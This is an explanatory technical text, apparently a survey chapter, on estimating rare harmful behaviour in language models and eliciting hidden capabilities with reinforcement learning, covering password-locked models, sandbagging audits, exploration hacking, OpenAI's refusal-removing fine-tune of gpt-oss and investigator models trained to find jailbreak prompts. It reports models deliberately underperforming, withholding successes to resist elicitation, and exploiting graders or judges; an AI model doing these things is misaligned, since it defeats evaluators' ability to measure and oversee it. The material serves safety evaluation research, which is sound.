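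A narrowed policy usually gives estimates that are too low. Suppose the target has ten kinds of harmful response, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, for a total p of 1 in 10,000. After training, the policy gives the first kind 99.99% of the time and the other nine kinds in the remaining 0.01%. An evaluator who draws 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing only the first kind, which gives an estimate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true value. In the other 5% of cases, at least one response of another kind appears, and its weight of about 0.9 raises the estimate to at least 18 times the true value. The estimates are correct on average because these rare overestimates offset the frequent underestimates.

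The usual check on precision wouldn't reveal the problem. In a sample that contains only the first kind, all the weights are the same, so the calculated error is zero. A second sample would most likely give the same result.

Angell and colleagues choose a proposal by minimising KL(ideal proposal ‖ proposal), which works against this kind of narrowing because it heavily penalises a proposal for leaving out harmful responses. GRPO's usual KL penalty runs in the opposite direction.

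A high estimate from a trained policy is therefore more informative than a low one. Weights can't be negative, so an estimate that is right on average can exceed ten times the true probability at most 10% of the time. If the estimate is well above the risk a developer can accept, the danger is probably real, provided the judge is right. A low estimate may mean only that training found one kind of harmful response and missed the others. Repeating the training with different random seeds might reveal some of them, but not if every run favours the response that was most common at the start.

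## Training the evaluated model to reveal a rare or hidden capability

Evaluators also train the model under test to find out whether it can perform a dangerous task at all, which is a simpler goal than estimating a probability. They train it by rewarding success, then test it again.

Evaluators train a model to reveal hidden capabilities partly because attackers could do the same. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes a policy that counts fine-tuning as part of elicitation and ties the effort to the resources of likely attackers.

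The other reason is that prompts may fail to bring out an ability the model already has. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability, so it can ask the model to answer as a professional translator, for example, but can't include a French–English dictionary. Nobody can try every prompt, so failed prompts don't prove that a capability is missing.

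Whether training revealed an ability or taught it hardly matters for an open-weight release, because an attacker could run the same training. The distinction matters much more to an evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability.

### The steps of a run

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real company, so they first choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous capability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves hidden text called the flag. The grader only has to check the flag. Grading is harder in biology, where a second model may have to compare long answers with an expert's marking guide.

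With group sampling, the model then attempts each task several times, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the model. Finally, the evaluator tests the trained model on tasks it hasn't seen. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Their model could browse the web, so they blocked sites that contained solutions.

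### The starting success rate

The outcome depends heavily on how often the model succeeds before training. Suppose a run has 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, for a total of 102,400 responses. The table shows how many successes to expect if the success rate stays at its starting value.

| Starting success rate | Expected successes | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 102 | practically zero |
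| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

With rewards of 0 or 1, a run without a success never updates the model, because the rewards within each group are all the same. At a starting success rate of 1 in 100,000, there is a 36% chance of this happening over 200 steps. A single success might not help much, because it affects only one update and may come too late for the model to build on it. At 1 in 10,000, a success appears about every 20 steps, and each one can make the next more likely.

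The evaluator could train for longer. If 1 in 100,000 responses succeeds, the evaluator needs about 300,000 responses, or 585 steps, for a 95% chance of at least one success. That may be practical for short answers but not for agent tasks that each take hours.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues tested elicitation on models whose abilities they had hidden. They fine-tuned capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They used the password to measure each model's full ability, then tried to recover that ability without it. The tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code and multiple-choice questions.

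The researchers used reinforcement learning methods that predate the wide use of GRPO. In expert iteration, the model wrote one solution to each of 640 problems and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64, repeating this process 50 times. Another method repeatedly trained the model on pairs of its own better and worse answers.

Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. They did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that rarely solves the problems. When the researchers made a locked model output random tokens, its samples contained no good behaviour for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

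Real hidden abilities may be harder to reach. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, which left some correct answers for reinforcement learning to find. They also found that small models trained from scratch with a password needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password lock intended to be harder to remove, in which training changes both the model's internal representations and its answers when the password is absent.

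### Starting from demonstrations

Demonstrations let a model learn a correct solution without sampling one first. On tasks that required long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by fine-tuning on a single good demonstration. On multiple-choice questions, they needed a few hundred demonstrations. One example can't teach a model to program, so the demonstration probably switches the model to behaviour it has already learned.

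A demonstration can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. If it raises the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, about 15% of groups of 16 will contain a success at the first step. If the rate doesn't fall after that, the expected number of successes over the 200-step run is at least 1,000.

This approach assumes that the evaluator has a correct solution from an expert or another model. Such a solution may be unavailable if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could demonstrate it. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from the weaker Llama-7B, the trained models outperformed Llama-7B but often fell far short of their performance with the password.

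*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning could close this gap in models trained to underperform. It used weaker models as supervisors on tasks in mathematics, science and competitive programming. When a supervisor was much weaker than the model, training on its demonstrations stopped the deliberate underperformance but didn't bring out the model's full ability. Reinforcement learning afterwards recovered the rest. The combination worked only if the model couldn't distinguish training from deployment. If it could, it might perform well in training and underperform again in deployment.

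### Easier tasks and partial credit

An evaluator without demonstrations can add easier tasks. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path through a network with ten branches, each ten points long. The model never produced a correct path, and plain Dr. GRPO with groups of five did not improve its performance.

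Three methods designed for scarce rewards failed as well. One rewarded the model for at least one success in several attempts. The other two scored each step of a solution by completing the solution several times from that point and counting the successes. If no completion succeeds, every step scores zero, so the step scores add no information to the final score. Using stronger models for the completions produced nonzero step scores, but the trained model still failed and often repeated characters or words.

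Adding an equal number of networks with five branches of five points solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. But easier tasks didn't always help. When Prakash and Buvanesh added networks with only two branches, the model often explored just two branches on the hard networks too. With branches of only two points, it learned to look up the answer instead of searching. Training on all difficulty levels together worked, so an evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which level will help. The evaluator still needs tasks that the model can sometimes solve and that use the skills the hard task requires. The experiment covered one small model and one kind of puzzle, and comparable easier tasks may not exist for every dangerous capability.

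Partial credit rewards progress on the hard task itself. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles that require programs in an invented language. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training it using GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward brought no improvement. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test case.

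They used this training as a warm-up and then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. Each step sampled 768 programs, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced a complete solution about every 13 steps. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. An evaluator who had stopped after 400 steps would probably have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

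Partial credit requires the evaluator to recognise progress, and GRPO can exaggerate the importance of that progress. If 15 programs pass two tests out of ten and one passes three, the better program gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as the only complete solution in a group of 16 would get. Training may therefore strongly reinforce a trick that passes one more test but doesn't lead to a solution.

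### OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight model

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system and don't name its algorithm, so their results aren't direct evidence about GRPO.

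The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. They then trained it separately for biology and for cybersecurity. The biology training used web browsing, existing question sets, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.

The released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. An evaluator who had tested only the released model would have mistaken a low propensity to answer for a lack of capability. The trained model remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

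In cybersecurity, the model solved slightly more professional-level challenges after training, but the gain was within the margin of error. It also failed every test on simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures came from weaknesses such as poor time management, trouble with tools and stopping too early. Supervised training on another model's solutions, along with other methods, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues extended a fitted curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

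The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model hadn't reached High in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release the original model.

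The test gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, rather than a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and basic agent tools. They also compared their fine-tuned model with other open-weight models that they hadn't fine-tuned for these tasks, so the comparison understates what those models could do.

### Auditing games for sandbagging

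Sandbagging means concealing a capability during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had trained any of the models.

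Both underperforming models imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges. To mislead the investigators, the first team gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

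| Model | Actual behaviour | Verdict before training | Verdict after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Underperformed on capture-the-flag | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Harmless | Wrongly accused | Cleared |
| Baobab | Harmless | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |
| Yew | Harmless | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They trained the models by supervised fine-tuning on a single correct solution to a task, not by reinforcement learning. This sharply raised Cedar's scores on the tasks where Cedar had underperformed. The team ran out of time to train Oak on capture-the-flag tasks, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its capture-the-flag score. Later analysis showed that one demonstration of such a task would have raised that score by about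 35 percentage points.

Training on a single demonstration also improved some harmless models, including Baobab, which gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions. Almost any model could learn to win at noughts and crosses this way, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model only had to copy the demonstration. The team also chose the training checkpoint with the largest gain on each evaluation, which could exaggerate the gains by chance.

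Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only needs to know a model's full ability can train every model and use the improved score, without determining why it improved. They suggest reinforcement learning for tasks where nobody can write a good demonstration but someone can judge the results. They didn't test this. Their password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to.

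### What a success means

A success after training shows that the trained model can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the original model does. Suppose training raises one model's success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 60% and another's from 1 in 100 to 60%. Both end at the same rate, although before training the second model's users would see the behaviour a thousand times as often. To learn the original rate, the evaluator has to sample the original model or use one of the estimation methods from the previous section.

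A success also doesn't prove that the original model had the ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that amplifies rare behaviours from training that changes which behaviours the model can reach. Sun and colleagues' warm-up seems closer to the second kind, since their original model produced no correct program in 12,800 attempts. However, its average success rate could still have been as high as about 2 in 10,000, so it may have been able to write a correct program on rare occasions.

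A large gain from training on just one demonstration suggests that the model already had the skill, especially if the gain spreads to other tasks. But the size of a gain doesn't reliably show how much a model was hiding. Supplying the password raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by only 13 points, much less than training on one demonstration did. Giving the same training to a model known to be harmless helps show how much improvement is normal, though Taylor and colleagues found that even this comparison could mislead.

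### What a failure means

A failed run may mean that the model lacks the capability, but the simplest alternative is that it never sampled a success, which the evaluator can check in the training records. If all 102,400 responses failed and the model never changed, its average success rate on those prompts is probably below 3 in 100,000. This rate is weak evidence of what the model could do after a demonstration or practice on easier tasks. If the records do contain successes, the run may have been too short or the updates too weak to build on them.

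A poor grader can also make a run fail. If it rejects correct answers, training can't reinforce them. If it accepts wrong answers when real successes are rare, most of the rewarded responses may be grading mistakes, and the measured reward could rise while the real success rate stayed near zero. In the weak-supervision experiments, reinforcement learning without demonstrations almost always taught the model to exploit the grader instead of solving the tasks. Evaluators can test a grader beforehand with answers they know to be right or wrong, and have experts check a sample of the responses it rewards.

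Alternatively, the model may have deliberately withheld its successes. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that models trained to do this could resist capability elicitation by reinforcement learning, although the researchers could detect and reverse the behaviour.

The evaluator can judge how much a failed run proves by hiding a known ability in a copy of the model and repeating the run with the same budget. Failure on the dangerous task is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability if training doesn't recover the planted ability either, and stronger evidence if it does. However, a planted ability may be easier to recover than one the model hides for other reasons.

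## Training a second model to find the prompts that trigger rare behaviour

If a behaviour appears on only a few prompts, sampling more responses to other prompts will never reveal it. An investigator model is a language model trained to write prompts that trigger the behaviour. It receives a description of the behaviour and writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge model scores how well the answer fits the description. This score is the investigator's reward. With GRPO, a group would consist of G prompts written for the same behaviour.

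The update changes only the investigator, so a successful prompt is evidence about the unmodified target, whereas training the target shows what an altered copy can do. An evaluator can send the same prompt to the target many times to confirm the behaviour and measure how often it occurs. This doesn't give the rate in deployment, because users may never write anything like the prompt.

An investigator has to find a success before it can learn from one, just like a model learning to solve hard problems.

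### Learning to work backwards from a response

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) first avoided this problem by looking for prompts that lead to one exact text. A single calculation gives the probability of that text after any prompt, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the target to write it. The evaluator can measure that a prompt with a probability of one in a billion is better than a prompt with a probability of one in a trillion, although neither would produce the text in practice.

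The researchers first trained the investigator with supervised learning. They had the target, Llama-3.1-8B, continue a million passages from web pages, always choosing the most likely next token. They then trained the investigator, which began as a copy of the same model, to predict each passage from its continuation. Running the target forwards is easy, and it provides examples for the much harder task of working backwards from an output to a prompt. After this stage, the investigator wrote prompts on the right topic, but they did not make the target very likely to produce the exact text.

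The next stage applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs of prompts. The investigator wrote five prompts for each of 25,000 texts. In each pair, the better prompt was the one after which the target gave the text a higher probability. DPO then minimises

−log σ(β × (log r_better − log r_worse))

Here r is the investigator's current probability of writing a prompt divided by its probability at the start of the stage, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as r for the better prompt increases relative to r for the worse one. A larger β keeps the investigator closer to its starting point.

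This method uses DPO rather than GRPO. Both compare several samples for the same task, but DPO has no group mean, advantage or clipping, and it uses only which prompt was better, not by how much. The results show what a trained investigator can find, but they aren't evidence of how GRPO would change one.

Most behaviours that concern evaluators don't correspond to one exact text. For behaviours described in words, such as stating a common misconception as fact, Li and colleagues trained one model to write a response that fits the description and a second to write a prompt that leads the target to that response. This split gives the second model a specific text to aim for, so its reward varies even when the target would almost never show the behaviour. In a test on such descriptions, where scores closer to zero are better, the two-part version scored −0.70. An investigator trained directly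 on the judge's verdict scored −1.13, no better than its supervised starting point.

### Why an investigator settles on one kind of prompt

An investigator that is rewarded only for triggering the behaviour gets no extra reward for finding a second kind of prompt that works. If two kinds work equally well, the one that is more common at the start of training can displace the other, just as a common correct solution can displace a rare one. A developer might then fix the one weakness that the investigator keeps finding and wrongly conclude that the behaviour is gone.

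Li and colleagues saw this with ordinary web text. In some runs, the investigator came to write mostly prompts that already contained the desired text, which the target then copied. Such prompts succeed but reveal little about the target. The researchers therefore defined an objective with three parts:

average log-probability of the text + β₁ × entropy of the prompts + β₂ × average log-probability of the prompts

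The first and last parts use the target's probabilities. Entropy is high when the investigator spreads its own probability over many prompts, and the last part favours fluent prompts over strings of nonsense. The investigator that maximises this objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

(probability of the text after the prompt)^(1/β₁) × (probability of the prompt)^(β₂/β₁)

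Suppose two equally fluent prompts lead to the text with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. With β₁ = 1, the best investigator writes the first prompt three times as often as the second. With β₁ = 0.6, the value used for web text, the ratio is about 6 to 1, and with β₁ = 0.1 it is about 59,000 to 1. Without the entropy term, the investigator would never write the second prompt.

When both weights equal 1, the formula describes an investigator that writes prompts in the proportions in which they would have preceded the text if the target had generated both. An evaluator could use such an investigator to find the prompts that most plausibly lead to a given response, although training only approximates this ideal.

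DPO sets β₁ and β₂ to the same value, so asking it for more variety also ties the prompts more closely to ordinary text. To separate the two, the researchers adapted the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an old method that solves an optimisation problem through a series of simpler ones. They trained several investigators in turn, each from the same supervised start, and gave each one the reward

log-probability of the text − λ × log-probability of the prompt under the earlier investigators

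where λ = β₁ − β₂, or 0.5 for web text. The earlier investigators count as a single mixture, with equal weight for each.

For example, suppose the text has a log-probability of −1 given a familiar prompt and −3 given a new kind of prompt, so the new prompt makes the text about seven times less likely. If the earlier investigators give the familiar prompt a log-probability of −20 and the new one −60, the rewards are −1 + 10 = 9 and −3 + 30 = 27, so the next investigator learns the new kind of prompt.

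The penalty works best when the earlier investigators still have some variety. An investigator that produces only a few exact wordings gives even slight rewordings a low probability, so the next investigator could earn the reward for novelty by changing a few words. In experiments on harmful requests, the researchers ran 15 iterations of DPO in each round but based the penalty on the second iteration, which used a similar strategy with more varied wording.

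The table shows results for 4,096 web texts that the investigators hadn't seen in training. Scores are based on the log-probability of the text, so a score closer to zero is better. The best score is for the most effective of several prompts written for the same text.

| Investigator | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO alone) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
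| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of all four | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO alone more than halved the entropy of the supervised model it started from. The mixture regained that variety, and its best prompt was better than DPO's, although its average prompt was worse. That best prompt is stronger evidence of useful variety than the entropy figure. The table averages the mixture's entropy over the four rounds, so it leaves out the differences between rounds, which the procedure was designed to create.

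After about the fourth round, further rounds brought only small gains. Running DPO for too many iterations was riskier, because performance could drop sharply and the investigator began to write gibberish.

Standard GRPO has no entropy term, so when every prompt in a group succeeds, nothing favours an uncommon approach. A reward for rare answers, like GAPO's, could in principle correct this if a program could distinguish kinds of prompt. Rewarding different wordings would be easier but less useful, since an investigator can reword a single idea indefinitely.

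### How often the investigators succeeded

Li and colleagues also tested their investigators on 50 requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. For each request, they drew 25 prompts and kept the one with the best predicted effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The supervised investigator succeeded on 42% of the requests, DPO alone on 98%, each of the later rounds on 80% to 88%, and the mixture on 98%. However, the reported entropy was 0.3 for DPO and 2.1 for the mixture. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would have missed this difference and had no reason to continue after the first round.

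The prompts the investigator found depended on the data used for its initial supervised training. When that data was real conversations, which might include attacks written by people, prompts optimised against Llama-3.1-8B also worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26% of the requests. With synthetic conversations, the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to zero, while success on Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 100%. An investigator can therefore succeed on every request and still miss kinds of prompt that it would have found with different starting data.

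For hallucinations, the researchers used 3,600 descriptions of false answers to factual questions and allowed 25 prompts per description. The supervised investigator elicited 81.7% of the false answers, DPO alone 83.7% and the mixture 85.2%. Combining 25 prompts from each of three rounds raised the rate to 93%, but part of the gain must come from three times as many attempts. On 3,804 descriptions of abnormal behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual, the rate rose from 75.5% after supervised training to 80.6% after DPO, and further rounds barely changed it.

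These success rates don't measure the target's propensity, and they also depend on the judges. The grader for harmful requests sometimes counted failures as successes, and the researchers saw investigator models exploit weaknesses in the judges used for training.

### The propensity bound

An exact text gives the investigator a reward that varies from prompt to prompt, but a description usually doesn't. The chance that a response fits a description is a sum over a vast number of possible responses, so the evaluator has to estimate it by sampling. When the behaviour is very rare, nearly every sample scores zero.

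In 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, proposed a solution called the propensity bound, or PRBO. A separate proposal model supplies the samples, and the reward is a lower bound that varies more smoothly than direct scores, according to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the lab's work.

Deriving a bound of this kind takes two steps and assumes that the judge's score lies between 0 and 1. First, as in importance sampling, the target's average score on a prompt equals the average over the proposal's responses, with each score multiplied by the response's probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal.

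Second, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. For example, the average of 1 and 0.01 is 0.505, with a logarithm of −0.68, while the average of their logarithms is −2.30. Therefore

log(target's average score) ≥ average of [log target probability − log proposal probability + log score]

The right-hand side is the lower bound. If every response from the proposal earns the full score of 1, the last term is zero, and the bound depends only on how much less likely the target is than the proposal to give those responses. A score of zero has no finite logarithm, so a practical version needs a small minimum score or a proposal that shows the behaviour reliably.

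Suppose one prompt triggers a behaviour once in 10 million responses and another once in a million. If 16 responses were sampled for each, almost certainly none would show the behaviour, and both prompts would receive zero reward. With a perfect proposal, the bound is −16.1 for the first prompt and −13.8 for the second, so the investigator can be trained to prefer the second even though the target has never shown the behaviour on either.

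The bound would also eliminate most silent groups under GRPO, because two prompts would rarely get the same reward. This isn't always helpful, because an evaluator can only estimate the bound from a limited number of proposal responses, so the rewards contain sampling noise. If all the prompts in a group are equally poor, dividing by the standard deviation would turn that noise into advantages of the usual size.

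Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained investigator models with GRPO in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*. They found that the best remedy for sparse rewards depended on whether they trained an investigator on one behaviour or on several together.

### How loose the bound can be

The bound is exact when the proposal is the target restricted to responses that show the behaviour. Otherwise it is too low. If every proposal response shows the behaviour fully, the gap is

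KL(proposal ‖ ideal proposal)

This is the reverse of the divergence that Angell and colleagues minimise when choosing a proposal for their estimates, and it penalises a narrow proposal less. In the earlier example of a target with ten equally likely kinds of harmful response, a proposal that produced only one kind would give a bound of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The bound is still valid, and it still rises when a prompt makes that kind of response more likely.

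Long responses can make the gap much larger, because small differences at each token multiply, as they do in importance weights. The bound can then be very low even if the target often gives the same harmful advice in other words.

If the gap between the bound and the true rate varies across prompts, the reward can also rank prompts in the wrong order. Suppose one prompt has a true rate of 1 in 1,000 but a bound 100 times too low, and another has a true rate of 1 in 20,000 but a bound 2 times too low. The second earns the higher reward, 1 in 40,000 against 1 in 100,000, although the behaviour is 20 times rarer on it. Training could therefore favour prompts that make the target's outputs resemble the proposal's over prompts that bring out the behaviour most often.

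As with estimates from a trained proposal model, a high bound is more informative than a low one, provided the evaluator has drawn enough responses to estimate it well. Once the investigator has raised the behaviour's rate enough to make direct sampling practical, the evaluator can check promising prompts by sampling from the target.

### What the searches found, and how often it occurs

Transluce used the bound to train investigators against open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 families, aiming to find realistic prompts rather than obvious attacks. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the investigators found concerning behaviours that were previously unknown, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The summary describes the training only as reinforcement learning and gives no rates,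 so it doesn't show whether GRPO can train such investigators or how common the behaviours were.

Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) do report rates in *WeirdChat*, a later Transluce project. They catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. One of their two search methods had access to the target's internals and gradually evolved prompts toward a behaviour, while the other generated and tested many prompts. They don't describe either method as a trained investigator, so the catalogue isn't evidence for the propensity bound.

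After grouping similar prompts, the researchers drew many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour appeared. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others almost every time. The new responses matter because a search keeps prompts that happened to work, so a prompt with a rate of 1% would look like a reliable trigger if judged by its one success alone. The search also favours prompts with high rates, since a behaviour with p = 1 in 10,000 on every prompt would seldom produce a success.

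The findings ranged from dangerous advice to oddities, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about an ethical dilemma. The researchers can't yet explain many of them.

Finding a reliable judge took considerable work because automated searches often exploited gaps in the judge's instructions, especially for behaviours that were hard to elicit. For example, an early version of the self-harm judge counted a harmless suggestion as a harmful recommendation. As in GRPO training, such mistakes matter more when the behaviour is rare, and a trained investigator would learn to produce more of them. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts the search found, then used a language model to revise the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the human labels. The final judge was Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the six models under test,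 so it scored some of its own responses.

### From a single prompt to a kind of request

In its work on abstractive red-teaming, Anthropic criticises automated prompt optimisation for tending to find highly specific queries that are unlikely to occur in that form in real use. Fixed sets of handwritten prompts contain far fewer queries than a model receives in deployment, so they miss rare failures.

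Abstractive red-teaming searches for categories of query instead. Each category is a description in ordinary language that covers many requests, and requests from a good category often lead the target to break a principle of its intended character. The evaluator can test a category on requests not used in the search to see whether the weakness extends beyond one wording. An estimate of how often users make such requests would then show how often the failure is likely to occur in deployment. If one request in 100,000 belongs to the category and the target misbehaves on 20% of those, the category contributes two failures per million requests.

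*Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes Transluce's preliminary work on a related approach. The researchers take prompts that investigators found and vary one feature at a time to see how each affects the behaviour. This could separate the part of a prompt that causes a failure from details that the investigator happened to repeat.

### Auditing agents without special training

Evaluators can also ask a capable language model to look for problems without training it to write successful prompts. Such an auditing agent plans its own tests, questions the target and interprets the answers. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers altered models to have particular unwanted behaviours and had an agent build tests for them. The tests distinguished the altered models from normal ones in 88% of runs. The failures were concentrated among subtle or rare behaviours.

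Rare behaviours would be difficult for such an agent because the responses it draws may contain no example. Subtle behaviours are also harder to judge. An investigator trained on a smoother reward could help by finding prompts that produce the behaviour more often. The 88% figure can't be compared directly with the success rates of Li and colleagues' investigators, because the agent's tests had to separate two models, while the investigators only had to bring out a specified behaviour in one.
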